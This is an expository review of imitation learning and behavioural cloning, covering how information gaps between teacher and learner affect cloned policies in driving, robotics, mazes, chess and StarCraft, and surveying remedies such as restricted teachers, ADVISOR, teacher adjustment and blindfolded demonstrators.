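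The first difference, visibility asymmetry, is that PDM-Lite reacts to things the learner's sensors cannot detect. If it brakes for a pedestrian behind a lorry, the recording shows a car stopping for no visible reason. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues changed PDM-Lite so that it ignored road users outside the learner's camera view, with allowance for weather and time of day, and reacted only to traffic lights within that view. Because the learner often cannot see speed limit signs, they also made PDM-Lite drive no faster than nearby traffic, even where the limit was higher.

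Uncertainty asymmetry arises when the teacher knows the scene more precisely than the learner does. A teacher that knows another car's exact speed and acceleration can safely pull out just in front of it, but a learner that estimates speed from pictures may misjudge the same gap. The new teacher therefore brakes near visible hazards even when it predicts no collision, and drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain. When it turns across oncoming traffic, it treats the oncoming vehicles as larger than they are.

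After these two changes, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues collected the same amount of data over the same areas and trained the same network on it. The network's score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on Longest6 v2 and from 83.6 to 84.9 on Bench2Drive. The teacher's score stayed at 73 on Longest6 v2 and fell slightly, from 97.0 to 96.8, on Bench2Drive, so a designer comparing the two teachers by score would have had no reason to prefer the one that produced the better clone.

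But the new teacher drove differently. On Longest6 v2 it completed 93% of its routes on average, compared with 100% for the old one, so it must have made up for the lost distance with fewer or less serious infractions. Wider safety margins could also explain the clone's improvement, because they would help any clone that steers imprecisely, even one that saw everything its teacher saw. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues changed visibility and uncertainty together, so their result doesn't show how much each contributed.

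### Telling the learner where to go

The third difference, intent asymmetry, is in how the route is specified. The teacher follows a detailed line through every lane change, while the learner receives only a target point, a satellite-navigation position further along the route. When the target point was far away or oddly placed, such as behind the car on a roundabout, the learner failed to plan a coherent path. When the point was in the next lane, the learner steered straight for it regardless of traffic. Both failures occurred in clear weather on open roads, so poor visibility did not cause them.

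Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues dealt with this by changing the learner. In TransFuser v5, a small recurrent layer near the output combined the target point with information about the scene from the rest of the network. They changed the architecture by removing this layer and supplying the target point earlier, alongside the scene information. They then changed the input by giving the network the previous, current and next target points.

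| Step | What changed | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original teacher and learner | | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Teacher restricted to what the learner can sense | Teacher | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Recurrent layer removed, target point supplied earlier | Architecture | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three target points | Input | 42.1 | 89.3 |

The change of teacher accounts for 59% of the total gain on Longest6 v2 but only 24% on Bench2Drive. These shares might differ if the changes had come in another order. Using three target points instead of one raised the Longest6 v2 score by 1.4 points, which is less than the variation between training runs, so the benefit is clearer on Bench2Drive.

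Reducing the target point's influence also made the network leave its route more often, although infractions fell overall. The old network tended to steer back towards the point after leaving its route, which corrected some of its compounding errors.

The final version of the learner scored 95 on Bench2Drive and 62 on Longest6 v2, but better alignment with the teacher was only part of the reason. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues also trained it on 73 hours of driving, up from 40, and gave it a wider camera view and radar. In a separate comparison that used a smaller network, adding radar to the cameras raised the Longest6 v2 score from 43 to 52. The researchers describe radar as another way to reduce the asymmetry, since it gives the learner more information without changing the teacher.

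Even this learner finished only 87% of the Bench2Drive routes without an infraction, compared with 97% for its teacher. In a town missing from its training data, on routes averaging 12 kilometres, its driving score was 3.5, compared with 36 for PDM-Lite. Driving scores are hard to interpret on routes this long because the penalties multiply. A car that commits one infraction per kilometre, each multiplying the safety factor by 0.7, would score 2.8 on a 10-kilometre route if it finished and 10.3 if it gave up after three kilometres. But the learner also did far worse on a version of the score that adjusts for distance, scoring 4.0 compared with 58.5 for PDM-Lite. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues attribute most of the gap that remains after alignment to the limits of cloning itself, such as compounding error.

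### Copying only where the learner can copy

A designer who cannot change the teacher can still choose when the learner should copy it. Weihs and colleagues propose a method called ADVISOR, which uses imitation in situations where the learner can reproduce the teacher's choice and reinforcement learning elsewhere. For each situation s, the training loss is

$$w(s)\,L_{\text{imitation}}(s) + \big(1-w(s)\big)\,L_{\text{reward}}(s).$$

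To set the weight w, ADVISOR trains a second policy purely by imitation, using only what the learner observes. This auxiliary clone shows how well copying would work. If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's action probabilities and the auxiliary clone's, and α is a number the designer chooses, then

$$w(s) = e^{-\alpha D(s)}.$$

When the teacher puts all its probability on one action and the auxiliary clone gives that action probability q, the divergence is −log q and the weight is q to the power α. In Poisoned Doors, the clone gives each free door a probability of one third. With α = 4, the weight on imitation is 1/81, or about 0.01, so the learner trains almost entirely on reward. Where the clone predicts the teacher's action with certainty, the weight is 1 and the learner only imitates.

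The corridor shows a weakness of this rule. The driver's clone gives "drive on" a probability of 0.8 and "slow down" 0.2, so with α = 4 the weight is 0.41 when she drives on and 0.0016 when she slows down. The learner would keep copying her fast driving and almost entirely ignore her slowing down, although it can't tell the two situations apart. The reward would have to correct this. Weihs and colleagues mention other ways to measure D that take all the matching situations into account.

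ADVISOR scored 1 in Poisoned Doors, the highest expected score possible without the teacher's knowledge. Pure reinforcement learning scored 0, so the teacher still helped. In a grid with rivers of lava, Weihs and colleagues corrupted the teacher so that it gave random instructions near the goal. ADVISOR scored 0.94 out of 1, while the best mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning scored 0.74 and pure imitation scored 0.02.

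The results in realistic simulated buildings were more mixed. When the task was to reach a given position, ADVISOR succeeded 88% of the time and reinforcement learning 79%. When the task was to find a given kind of object, ADVISOR succeeded 23% of the time after a tenth of the training, compared with 11% for reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning finished slightly ahead, with 32% to 30%.

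In the earlier *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017), learners that copied a teacher with full knowledge of the state also improved quickly and then levelled off at a low level. They were overtaken by a reinforcement learner that used the full state only in its critic, the part of the program that estimates future reward during training, so its policy never depended on information it would later lack.

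A common way to combine imitation and reinforcement learning is to imitate first and then learn from reward. *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (2026) trains a camera-guided drone this way. A teacher that knows the drone's exact state first labels the situations the learner reaches, as in DAgger, and reinforcement learning follows. This order works badly in problems like Poisoned Doors.

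### Teachers that learn to be imitable

If the teacher is a network, training can adapt it to the learner. Warrington, Lavington and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs*, propose A2D, an algorithm that trains the two together. The learner imitates the teacher as in DAgger, and A2D then refines the teacher using runs in which the learner was in control. They report that the resulting teacher is safe to imitate and that its learners outperform those that imitate a fixed teacher. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) proposes an alternative that needs less computation and adjusts the teacher only once.

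Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, put the learner's difficulties into the teacher's reward. They start from a known bound, which limits how far the learner's performance can fall below the teacher's by how much the two disagree in the situations the teacher visits. Imitation normally reduces that disagreement by changing the learner. Messikommer and colleagues also change the teacher, which learns to maximise

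$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t\Big[r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{learner}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big],$$

where r is the ordinary reward, γ discounts later rewards and λ sets the size of the penalty. The teacher loses points for entering situations in which the learner would act differently, so it has a reason to avoid them. It also receives direct training to act more like the learner in the situations it does visit. Producing a camera picture for every step would be slow, so a third network predicts the learner's action from the teacher's observations. Only a sample of situations needs both kinds of observation.

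In one maze experiment, the teacher can tell safe path squares from lava, but the learner sees both only as occupied. Reaching the goal earns 10 points and each new path square earns 0.5, so an ordinary teacher walks through the maze. Neither a behavioural clone nor DAgger could follow it. An adjusted teacher also loses points equal to λ, set at 1.9, times the divergence between its policy and the learner's. If the learner is equally likely to choose either of two directions and the teacher is certain of one, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69, and the teacher loses 1.3 points, more than it earns for a new path square. This teacher walked around the outside of the maze, and its learner reached the goal in every test.

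Messikommer and colleagues then trained a drone to fly between pillars. The teacher knew where the pillars were and did not need to see them, whereas the learner had a forward-facing camera. They report that all the teachers succeeded more than 98% of the time, but the learner succeeded 5% of the time with cloning and 8% with DAgger. With an adjusted teacher, the learner succeeded 46% of the time. The adjusted teacher had begun to turn the drone in the direction of flight, which kept the pillars in the camera's view.

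Most of that improvement, though, came from having the teacher and learner share the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into actions. With the shared layer but no adjustment of the teacher, the learner already reached 0.38. Adjusting the teacher added a further 0.08, which is small compared with the variation over three training runs. The adjustment seemed to matter more when a robot arm had to open a drawer. The table of results gives success rates of 0.61 without it and 0.88 with it, though the text gives the second figure as 0.77. Some of the adjusted teachers moved the arm out of the way so that the camera could see the handle.

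### Inferring the goal when there is no reward

ADVISOR and the adjustable teachers all rely on a reward signal, which many people who use cloning don't have. Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024) try to do without one in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*. Their example is a robot that learns from people how to pick fruit. People judge ripeness partly by touch. A robot that has no sense of touch should turn a fruit round when it is unsure and look at the other side, but no human picker demonstrates that.

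The main test problem has two doors, with gold worth 10 points behind one and a tiger worth −100 behind the other. The teacher knows where the gold is. The learner can listen for the tiger, for a penalty of 1 point. A clone opens a door at random and averages −45 points before the small discount for delay. If listening always reveals the tiger, a learner that listens first earns 9 points.

The method has three stages:

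1. It infers a reward function from the demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning, taking into account that the teacher knew something hidden.
2. The designer supplies a prior, a probability distribution over the cost of exploratory actions that the teacher never took, such as listening.
3. Reinforcement learning in a simulator finds the policy with the highest expected value under these inferred and assumed rewards.

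The second stage is essential because the demonstrations contain no information about listening. The teacher would behave the same way whether the penalty for listening was 1 point or 1,000. At 1 point the learner should listen, but at any penalty above 55 points it would do better to open a door at random. In the experiments, the learner never opened a door when the prior made listening too attractive, and it listened too little when the prior made the penalty too high. A middle range of priors worked well.

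Vuorio and colleagues tested the method only on small problems, including a grid in which the learner received pictures. They also gave the program the correct formula for inferring the hidden fact from experience, a formula that a designer would usually have to approximate.

The remedies make quite different demands on the designer.

| Remedy | Teacher | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting the teacher (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues) | A program with rules that the designer can edit | Knowledge of what the learner can sense, and tuning for the task |
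| ADVISOR (Weihs and colleagues) | Can stay as it is | A reward, practice, and an auxiliary clone |
| A2D (Warrington and colleagues) | A network trained from scratch with the learner | A reward and practice |
| Adjusting the teacher's reward (Messikommer and colleagues) | A network trained with the learner | A reward, practice, and some situations with both sets of observations |
| Bayesian remedy (Vuorio and colleagues) | Can stay as it is | A simulator, known features that determine the reward, a prior on the cost of exploring, and a list of the situations where exploring is allowed |

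Nguyen, Baisero and colleagues point out that ADVISOR can't make good use of the teacher until the auxiliary clone is properly trained, and that A2D has to wait for its teacher. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues consider joint training impractical for large driving simulators, because it needs resource-intensive interaction and effective teachers are often rule-based programs that gradient methods cannot adjust.

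### Cues the teacher did not use

A learner can also receive information that the teacher ignored, such as the previous action. Suppose the corridor driver switches between driving and waiting in one decision out of a hundred. A rule that always repeats the previous action agrees with her in 99% of the recorded decisions. But a robot controlled by that rule never changes its first action, so if it starts by waiting, it never drives.

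Researchers call this kind of mistake causal confusion, because the learner treats something that merely accompanies the teacher's action as its cause. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine studied it in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). When the cue is the learner's own previous action, it is usually called the copycat problem. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports that de Haan and colleagues and two later papers found that clones could fail completely when their input contained information about previous actions.

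Chuang and colleagues cloned a scripted driver in CARLA that had access to the position and speed of everything around it. Their learner received the current camera picture and six earlier ones. It needed the earlier pictures to judge motion, but they also showed how the car had just been moving, and therefore the teacher's last action. In 69% of the recorded steps, the teacher's action was almost identical to the one before. The clone typically failed by stopping for an obstacle and never starting again.

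Chuang and colleagues tested whether the clone was relying on its previous action. They selected moments when the car was moving and the clone chose to keep driving, then replaced the earlier pictures with copies of the current one, so that the car appeared to have been standing still. The road ahead had not changed, but the clone chose to stay still in 41% of cases.

Their remedy splits the network in two. One part receives the whole series of pictures and learns to predict only the change in the teacher's action, so the previous action no longer gives it an easy answer. The other part combines the resulting features with the current picture to choose the action. The share of cases in which the car stopped fell from 41% to 16%. The number of successful drives in heavy traffic, on 25 routes in four kinds of weather, rose from 34 to 52.

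A clone with only the current picture succeeded 13 times, so the earlier pictures helped despite the copycat problem. These results therefore don't show that a clone should receive less information. The claim that earlier pictures can make a clone worse overall rests on the earlier papers. DAgger succeeded 43 times with 150,000 labels from the teacher.

The copycat problem is related to the self-delusion in the lever game. In the recordings, a stationary car is good evidence that the teacher saw a reason to stop, but when the clone is driving, the car may be stationary only because the clone stopped by mistake a moment earlier. The learner in *LEAD* made a similar error with the target point, which lay close to the teacher's path in the recordings, although the teacher did not steer by it.

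It is uncertain how far larger networks and more data would solve this problem. If the current picture fully determines the teacher's action, a perfect fit would rule out copying the previous action, which is wrong whenever the teacher changes what it does. But those changes are rare and contribute little to the average loss. If the picture leaves the action in doubt, the previous action stays informative however much data there is. Chuang and colleagues note that the copycat problem isn't a case of overfitting, since the clone also predicts well on recordings it was not trained on. In Park and Levine's experiments with abundant data, a history of past states could also hurt the clones, but they did not establish whether copying was the cause.

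### The difference between a program and a person

In these experiments, the teacher and learner had the same body and task. The designers varied what the two could observe and, in *LEAD*, how precisely they knew the traffic and the route. The results are good evidence that such differences harm clones, but they provide little evidence about teachers whose goals, roles or abilities differ from the learner's.

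These experiments may also exaggerate some problems that human teachers would cause. A human driver, like the learner, can't see through a lorry, and most people slow down in heavy rain without needing a rule. But people also have habits, memories and passing intentions that a designer can't read from a file. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work with human demonstrations. When they used simulated data to help train networks for benchmarks based on real driving, they used only the scene labels and left out the teacher's driving, because its style differed from the human drivers'. The resulting improvement comes from better perception and doesn't test the restricted teacher.

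If the teacher is a program, its designer can stop it from reacting to hidden pedestrians by changing a few rules. The nearest equivalent for a human teacher is to have her drive using only the learner's camera feed, but she would still know from experience that children tend to follow a ball into the road.

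## Experiments with human demonstrators

Experimenters who work with human teachers can correct a person's recordings afterwards or limit what she sees while she makes them.

### Learning to fly

In 1992 Sammut, Hurst, Kedzier and Michie cloned the behaviour of three people who flew an aircraft in a simulator. According to *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001), each pilot flew the same route 30 times, from take-off through two turns to landing. The simulator logged the aircraft's state whenever a pilot moved a control, up to 1,000 times per flight and about 90,000 times in all.

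The learning program turned these events into decision trees, which are nested if-then rules. It built one tree for each of four controls in each of the seven stages of the flight, so a pilot's clone consisted of 28 trees. A hand-written program switched between the stages. Each pilot got a separate clone because the three pilots flew differently. For example, a pilot can hold a steady altitude by adjusting the throttle or by repeatedly tilting the nose up and down.

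Pilots also react more slowly than a program, taking at least a second to respond to a sudden event. When a pilot moves the stick, he is responding to an earlier state of the aircraft. The experimenters therefore paired each action with an earlier state, then delayed the clone's commands by the same amount. Under one take-off rule, the clone pulls back the stick until the nose is 4 degrees above the horizon. The delay lets the nose keep rising to about 11 degrees, close to the angle the pilot usually reached. Without the delay, the clone would have levelled out too low. The correction is only approximate, because pilots often anticipate where the aircraft will be and prepare a response.

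The clones flew very smoothly. Bain and Sammut believe that pruning removed the effects of the pilot's slips and of corrections made after moments of inattention, both of which appear in the logs. Pruning cuts off branches of a tree that rest on few examples. The experimenters pruned each tree increasingly heavily until it could no longer control the aircraft, and kept the smallest tree that worked. Bain and Sammut call the result a "clean-up effect", which Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie had also found in 1990. Finding the right amount of pruning took test flights in the simulator, so the clones' quality depended partly on those flights.

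A clone could fail entirely outside the range of the recordings. Bain and Sammut attribute this to the form of the rules, which link situations to actions without representing any goal. A clone that has learned to pull the stick below 4 degrees has no information about what pulling it is for, so it cannot find another way to get the same result. Training with disturbances helped somewhat. Their later work separates learning the goals from learning the actions that achieve them.

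### Swinging up a pendulum

Learning the goal separately can also help when teacher and learner have different bodies. In *Robot learning from demonstration*, Atkeson and Schaal (1997) wanted a robot arm, built roughly like a human one, to swing a pendulum up. According to Davies's (2000) summary, a computer vision system first observed a person doing it by hand.

In *Learning tasks from a single demonstration* (1997), Atkeson and Schaal report that mimicking a person's motion was not adequate for a pendulum task. Their robot instead learned a reward function from one human demonstration and a model of the task from repeated attempts, then planned its own movement. The failure of mimicry doesn't prove that a clone would also have failed, because a clone would respond to the pendulum's position at every step, while a replayed movement takes no account of it.

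Schaal (1997) compared several ways of using a demonstration to speed up reinforcement learning. In general nonlinear problems, the demonstration greatly sped up only methods that learned a model of the task. With such a method, a robot arm learned to balance a pole in a single trial after watching a person for 30 seconds.

### Hiding the task from the teacher

In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) hid part of the task from the human teacher's screen but recorded the full view for the learner. They expected a teacher who couldn't see the solution to search for it, and expected a search to carry over to new tasks better than a direct solution would.

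In the robot experiment, a person steered a robot arm to insert a peg into a hole of the same shape. The arm started 10 centimetres above the hole, with the peg turned by a random angle of up to 60 degrees either way. With a clear view, the person could see from the cameras on the robot's wrist how far to turn the peg. In the blindfolded condition, a program covered the shape of the hole on the screen, and the person had to find the angle by trial and error. Averaged over five training shapes, a demonstration took 72 steps (roughly 7 seconds) with the hole visible and 149 steps (roughly 15 seconds) with it hidden.

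Zisselman and colleagues collected 400 demonstrations per shape in each condition. They trained clones on two to five of the shapes and tested them on ten, with 24 attempts per shape. Clones of the blindfolded teachers did better on all the shapes, and their advantage was larger when there were fewer training shapes. Another test replaced the mask with random noise on the teacher's screen. The clones in this test were trained on a square and a star, but never on a plus or an ellipse.

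| Teacher's view | Successful demonstrations | Clone's success, square and star | Clone's success, plus and ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 71%, 67% | 20%, 17% |
| Mild noise | 96% | 100%, 88% | 96%, 79% |
| Stronger noise | 95% | 92%, 71% | 58%, 62% |
| Severe noise | 58% | 46%, 38% | 21%, 54% |
| Hole masked | 100% | 96%, 96% | 100%, 96% |

The noise comparison used 400 demonstrations per noise level, while the main experiment used 400 per shape. The last row may therefore be based on more data than the others, but the first four rows are comparable with each other.

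The teacher with a clear view had the same cameras, arm and goal as the learner, but she could also judge the angle of a hole she had never seen before. A network trained on two shapes could not, so her direct solution was a poor one to copy. Hiding the hole stopped her from relying on this ability.

The peg results may have other explanations. The blindfolded teachers' clones also did better on the square and the star, which every clone had trained on. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that these clones coped better with changes in lighting and errors in the robot's control. A person who searches makes mistakes and recovers from them, so a clone trained on her recordings can learn to correct its own. Some of the gain may come from less compounding error. The blindfolded recordings were also about twice as long, and the researchers gave the peg demonstrations themselves, knowing which result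 they hoped for.

Their experiment with video games deals with some of these problems. Twenty volunteers each played 200 levels of two games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. In one game a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, and in the other a thief must also collect keys to open coloured locks. Everyone played each level once with the whole level visible and once with only the character's immediate surroundings visible. In both games, clones of the full-view play and clones of the restricted-view play scored similarly on the levels they had trained on, but the restricted-view clones did better on new levels.

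In the maze, reaching the cheese earns 10 points. For a further comparison on 100 training levels, the ordinary clone was trained on extra demonstrations so that its data had as many steps as the blindfolded data. The table also includes an earlier result for a clone of a program trained on the game by reinforcement learning.

| Teacher | Training levels | Recorded steps | Average score on new levels |
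|---|---|---|---|
| People with a full view | 100 | 57,166 | 3.35 |
| People with a full view, extra demonstrations | 100 | 115,290 | 3.65 |
| Blindfolded people | 100 | 103,238 | 6.37 |
| Program | 200 | 1,000,000 | 4.46 |

The amount of data can't explain the difference, but its variety might. A demonstrator who sees the whole maze rarely enters a dead end, so doubling her demonstrations adds few examples of how to get out of one.

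### The error bound for a blindfolded teacher

Zisselman and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a clone falls short of the best policy for each task, averaged over all tasks. Suppose the teacher demonstrates m tasks, n times each, and there are |A| possible actions. As before, R is the most points a run can earn, T is the horizon and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. Leaving out constants, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

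$$\text{shortfall} \;\lesssim\; RT\left(\varepsilon_{\text{teacher}} + \varepsilon_{\text{fit}} + \sqrt{\frac{I\,|A|\log(|A|/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{\log(|\Pi|\,m/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

- The factor RT allows for T decisions, each of which could lose the whole score.
- ε with subscript "teacher" is how often the teacher's action differs from the best one for the task.
- ε with subscript "fit" is how often the clone disagrees with the recordings it trained on.
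- The square root is the error from having seen only m tasks. I is the mutual information between the task and whatever the teacher bases her actions on. If there are four equally common tasks and she knows exactly which one she faces, I is two bits. If she acts on nothing that distinguishes them, I is zero.
- The last term is the error that remains within the demonstrated tasks, and more demonstrations of each task reduce it.

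Since the teacher's information, I, is divided by the number of tasks, m, cutting I to a quarter reduces the square root as much as demonstrating four times as many tasks.

In the proof, wherever the clone departs from the best policy, either the teacher departs from it too or the clone disagrees with the teacher. A result by Foster and colleagues limits that disagreement on the demonstrated tasks. Extending the bound from those tasks to all tasks adds the square root, which comes from work by Kawaguchi and colleagues on information and generalisation in deep learning. Zisselman and colleagues apply that work to the information inside the teacher. But the clone receives the unmasked pictures, so it could still pick up details of the training tasks that the teacher never used.

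The formula is a useful guide to what helps, but it does not give a useful estimate of the error. In the maze, T is 500, there are four actions and m is 200. If I is 1, δ is 0.05 and success counts as one point, the square-root term alone allows a shortfall of about 148 points, ignoring constants, when the largest possible shortfall is one. The theorem also assumes a teacher who always acts the same way given the same history, and a finite set of actions, whereas the peg robot's actions were continuous. The experiments measured how much the teachers explored but did not measure I. A blindfolded player learns about the maze as she walks through it, so I does not drop to zero just because she starts without a map.

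### What a less informed teacher cannot show

A blindfolded teacher takes longer, and a clone that learns from her demonstrations will too. In the maze, the volunteers averaged 52 steps with the blindfold and 29 without. A blindfolded teacher also never demonstrates how to use the information on the hidden part of the screen. A clone of the peg teacher receives a clear picture of the hole, but the recordings it learns from contain no example of someone reading the angle from that picture.

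Zisselman and colleagues argue that this often doesn't matter, because the teacher's error term can be zero if the reward depends only on eventual success. Any route to the cheese is then optimal. For rewards that depend on speed, they cite an upper bound on this term that grows with the logarithm of the horizon. But they define the term as an error rate, which can't exceed one, so a bound of that size doesn't show that the error is small. Searching also works only if wrong attempts do no lasting harm. If a badly aligned peg broke on contact, a blindfolded teacher could not safely search for the angle.

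Hiding too much from the teachers makes their demonstrations worse. Under severe noise, the peg teachers failed 42% of the time, and their clones did worse on the training shapes than clones of teachers with a clear view. Zisselman and colleagues acknowledge that each domain may need its own kind of blindfold, and they leave open how to determine how much to hide. With many more training tasks, the square-root term would shrink for every teacher, so a blindfold would bring less benefit to offset the slower behaviour.

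### Showing and doing

The people who demonstrated the peg task knew they were producing training data, and that knowledge can change how someone acts. In *Showing versus doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) ran two experiments that compared people performing a task with people demonstrating it. Milli and Dragan reanalysed the one with coloured tiles. People demonstrating the task changed their behaviour systematically, as a mathematical model of deliberate teaching predicted. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which makes no allowance for teaching, nevertheless learned better from the demonstrations than from the ordinary performances.

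A clone may not get this benefit. Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue in a later paper that pauses, repetitions and exaggerations can carry meaning in a demonstration because both people understand that one is trying to convey something. A clone doesn't understand this, so it would just copy them, including the loops over the safe tiles.

*Show or Tell?* (2020) reports a cooperative teaching game in which teaching by language suffered more than teaching by demonstration when teacher and learner perceived different things. But demonstrations were less likely than language to convey nuanced information.

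### What an inconsistent teacher meant

People also do things they don't mean to, such as pressing the wrong button or overshooting a target. These mistakes are harder to handle in large collections of teleoperated robot data, which combine operators of unequal skill and contain too many recordings for anyone to check them all. In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) propose Counter-BC, a version of cloning that allows that the teacher may have meant a slightly different action from the one she took.

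For each recorded action, let C be the set of all actions within a distance Δ of it. Write π(C | o) for the total probability that the policy gives to this set, and π with subscript C for the policy's probabilities rescaled to sum to one within it. The loss for one recorded pair is

$$-\sum_{a' \in C}\pi_C(a' \mid o)\log \pi(a' \mid o) \;=\; H(\pi_C) - \log \pi(C \mid o).$$

The entropy H is smallest when the policy puts all its probability on a single action. The other term is smallest when the policy puts all its probability inside the set. The loss doesn't favour the recorded action over others in the set, so the clone can choose any action near it without penalty.

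Suppose the corridor driver means to steer at 0.3 but her hand slips and she steers at 0.5. With Δ = 0.4, a clone that steers at 0.3 has the same loss there as one that steers at 0.5. A network tends to give similar actions for similar pictures, so if her recordings of similar situations point to 0.3, the clone can steer at 0.3 here as well. The method is ordinary cloning when Δ = 0. If Δ is large enough to include every action, any policy that always picks a single action per situation has the lowest loss, even if it ignores the recordings.

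Sagheb and Losey had 20 people each use a joystick to play air hockey with a robot arm for two minutes. They pooled the recordings and trained clones on samples of 200 to 3,200 actions, or 10 seconds to under three minutes of play. Across 50 rounds of training per method, Counter-BC hit the puck significantly more often than ordinary cloning and two other methods designed for imperfect teachers.

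They also report average improvements over ordinary cloning in four simulated tasks. The gain was 10% in driving across an intersection, 39% in balancing a pole and 21% in moving a can with recordings from six people of mixed skill. It was 2,370% in a car-racing game, where the ordinary clone scored about a twenty-fifth as high. With enough recordings, an ordinary clone should average out random slips, so the method is likely to help most when data are scarce.

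Counter-BC can perform worse than ordinary cloning if Δ is much larger than the teacher's errors. Sagheb and Losey recommend values between 0.2 and 0.5 after rescaling the actions, and name the choice of Δ as a limitation. The method also tends to keep only one of several ways to do a task. This is harmless when a robot can pass a box on either side. But if the teachers had different goals, the clone would probably learn only one of their tasks, so the method is suited to teachers with the same goal.

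### Can a clone beat its teachers?

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ask when a clone can outperform every teacher it copied. Suppose three chess players each miss the best move in a different third of positions. A clone that samples its moves from the probabilities it has learned finds the best move two-thirds of the time, just as each player does. More generally, if every teacher contributes equally in every position, such a clone's expected reward is the average of the teachers' rewards, which cannot exceed the best teacher's.

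The result changes if the clone always plays its most probable move, which is effectively a majority vote. In every position, two of the three players find the best move, so this clone never goes wrong. If all three players instead went wrong in the same positions, the clone would too, and it would be no better than they are.

A setting called temperature controls how the clone chooses its actions. At a temperature of 1, the clone draws from its learned probabilities, and near 0 it almost always takes the most probable action. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that a clone at low temperature can also outperform a single teacher who plays the best move most of the time and otherwise picks at random. This resembles the clean-up effect, in which pruning removed a pilot's occasional slips.

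"Transcendence: Generative Models Can Outperform The Experts That Train Them" tested whether imitators can surpass their teachers, using games from Lichess, an online chess server. Each network learned to predict the next move from the text of earlier moves, without seeing the board or being told the rules. One trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another on games by players rated up to 1,300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1,500. Sampling moves at a temperature of 0.001, the first two reached a rating of around 1,500, well above any of their teachers. The third did not surpass its teachers.

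The gain came mostly from a small number of positions. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used Stockfish, a strong chess program, to judge the moves of the network with the lowest cap. A low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. One would expect this if the vote mainly prevented occasional blunders.

They attribute the third network's failure to a lack of diversity among its teachers. In positions common enough to measure, moves varied less in the data with the higher rating caps. Stronger players may share the same mistakes, which would then not cancel out as weaker players' scattered mistakes may. But this explanation rests on three data sets, and the first two networks reached about the same level although their teachers' rating caps differed by 300 points. The networks also had to play without seeing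 the board, and a limit on how well they could do this could produce the same pattern.

A majority vote can also discard the demonstrators' knowledge. At the corridor's blind corner, an ordinary clone sometimes slows down, at random, but a clone at low temperature always drives on at full speed because that is the most common action in the recordings. The method works on the assumption that unusual actions are mistakes, but here the unusual action, slowing down, avoids a collision.

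Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the diversity condition with simulated teachers who wrote sentences about invented facts. Each teacher knew a fixed share of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A language model trained on 100 teachers who were each right 20% of the time answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 its accuracy stayed close to the teachers'. On a typical question, about 20 teachers agree on the right answer while the other 80 spread their answers over many wrong ones, so the right answer is the most common.

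Real people's mistakes are rarely so independent. Abreu and colleagues note that people outside a field often share misconceptions about it, so a vote among them would favour the misconception. A clone can still do better than every teacher if each one mostly writes about what they know. For two teachers, Abreu and colleagues prove that this requires a positive correlation across questions between how much more one teacher writes than the other and how much better that teacher's answers are. In their experiments they could set how closely each teacher kept to familiar subjects, but anyone collecting human recordings has to find out whether the people who contribute most also know most.

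## Large systems trained on human control data: games, robots and cars

When a person records a few hundred demonstrations, designers can restrict what that person sees to what the learner will see. Large systems learn from thousands of hours of recordings, many of which people made for their own purposes, so designers have to give the learner the same information and controls that those people had. This is fairly easy in video games, because a program can use the same screen and controls as a player.

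Cloning should work best where demonstrations are plentiful and the learner can't easily practise. Large systems are an imperfect test of this, because their builders usually add practice wherever they can. When a game can run in thousands of copies at once, cloning tends to be the first stage of training, but otherwise it may be the only stage.

### StarCraft: a clone that went on to practise

*StarCraft II* is a strategy game in which each player runs an economy and an army and sees only what their own units can see. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes how DeepMind's AlphaStar learned to play it. AlphaStar began by cloning the play in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, or roughly 160,000 hours at about ten minutes a game. The clone then trained further on 16,000 games won by players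 rated above 6,200.

In online games against people, the clone's average rating was 3,699, higher than 84% of ranked players. This is impressive for a system that had never practised, but the clone played only about as well as the weakest players in the first set of recordings, who all had ratings above 3,500. Even after the further training, its rating was about 2,500 points below those of the players in the second set.

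AlphaStar's designers tried to put the program in a human player's position. It had to move a camera to see a different part of the map in detail, could carry out at most 22 distinct actions in five seconds, and took about a tenth of a second to respond to what it observed. But it received a list of units and their attributes instead of a picture, and it could select units across the map more freely than a person can. Vinyals and colleagues report that it didn't seem to exploit these advantages, and they attribute this to its training on human play.

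A player also has a plan that the screen doesn't show, such as an early attack. A clone that can't tell which plan a player is following will mix the plans together. During training, the network therefore received a summary of each game, listing the first 20 buildings and units the player made and what else the player used. The designers left the summary blank 10% of the time so that the network would also learn to play without one, which is how it played in the online games.

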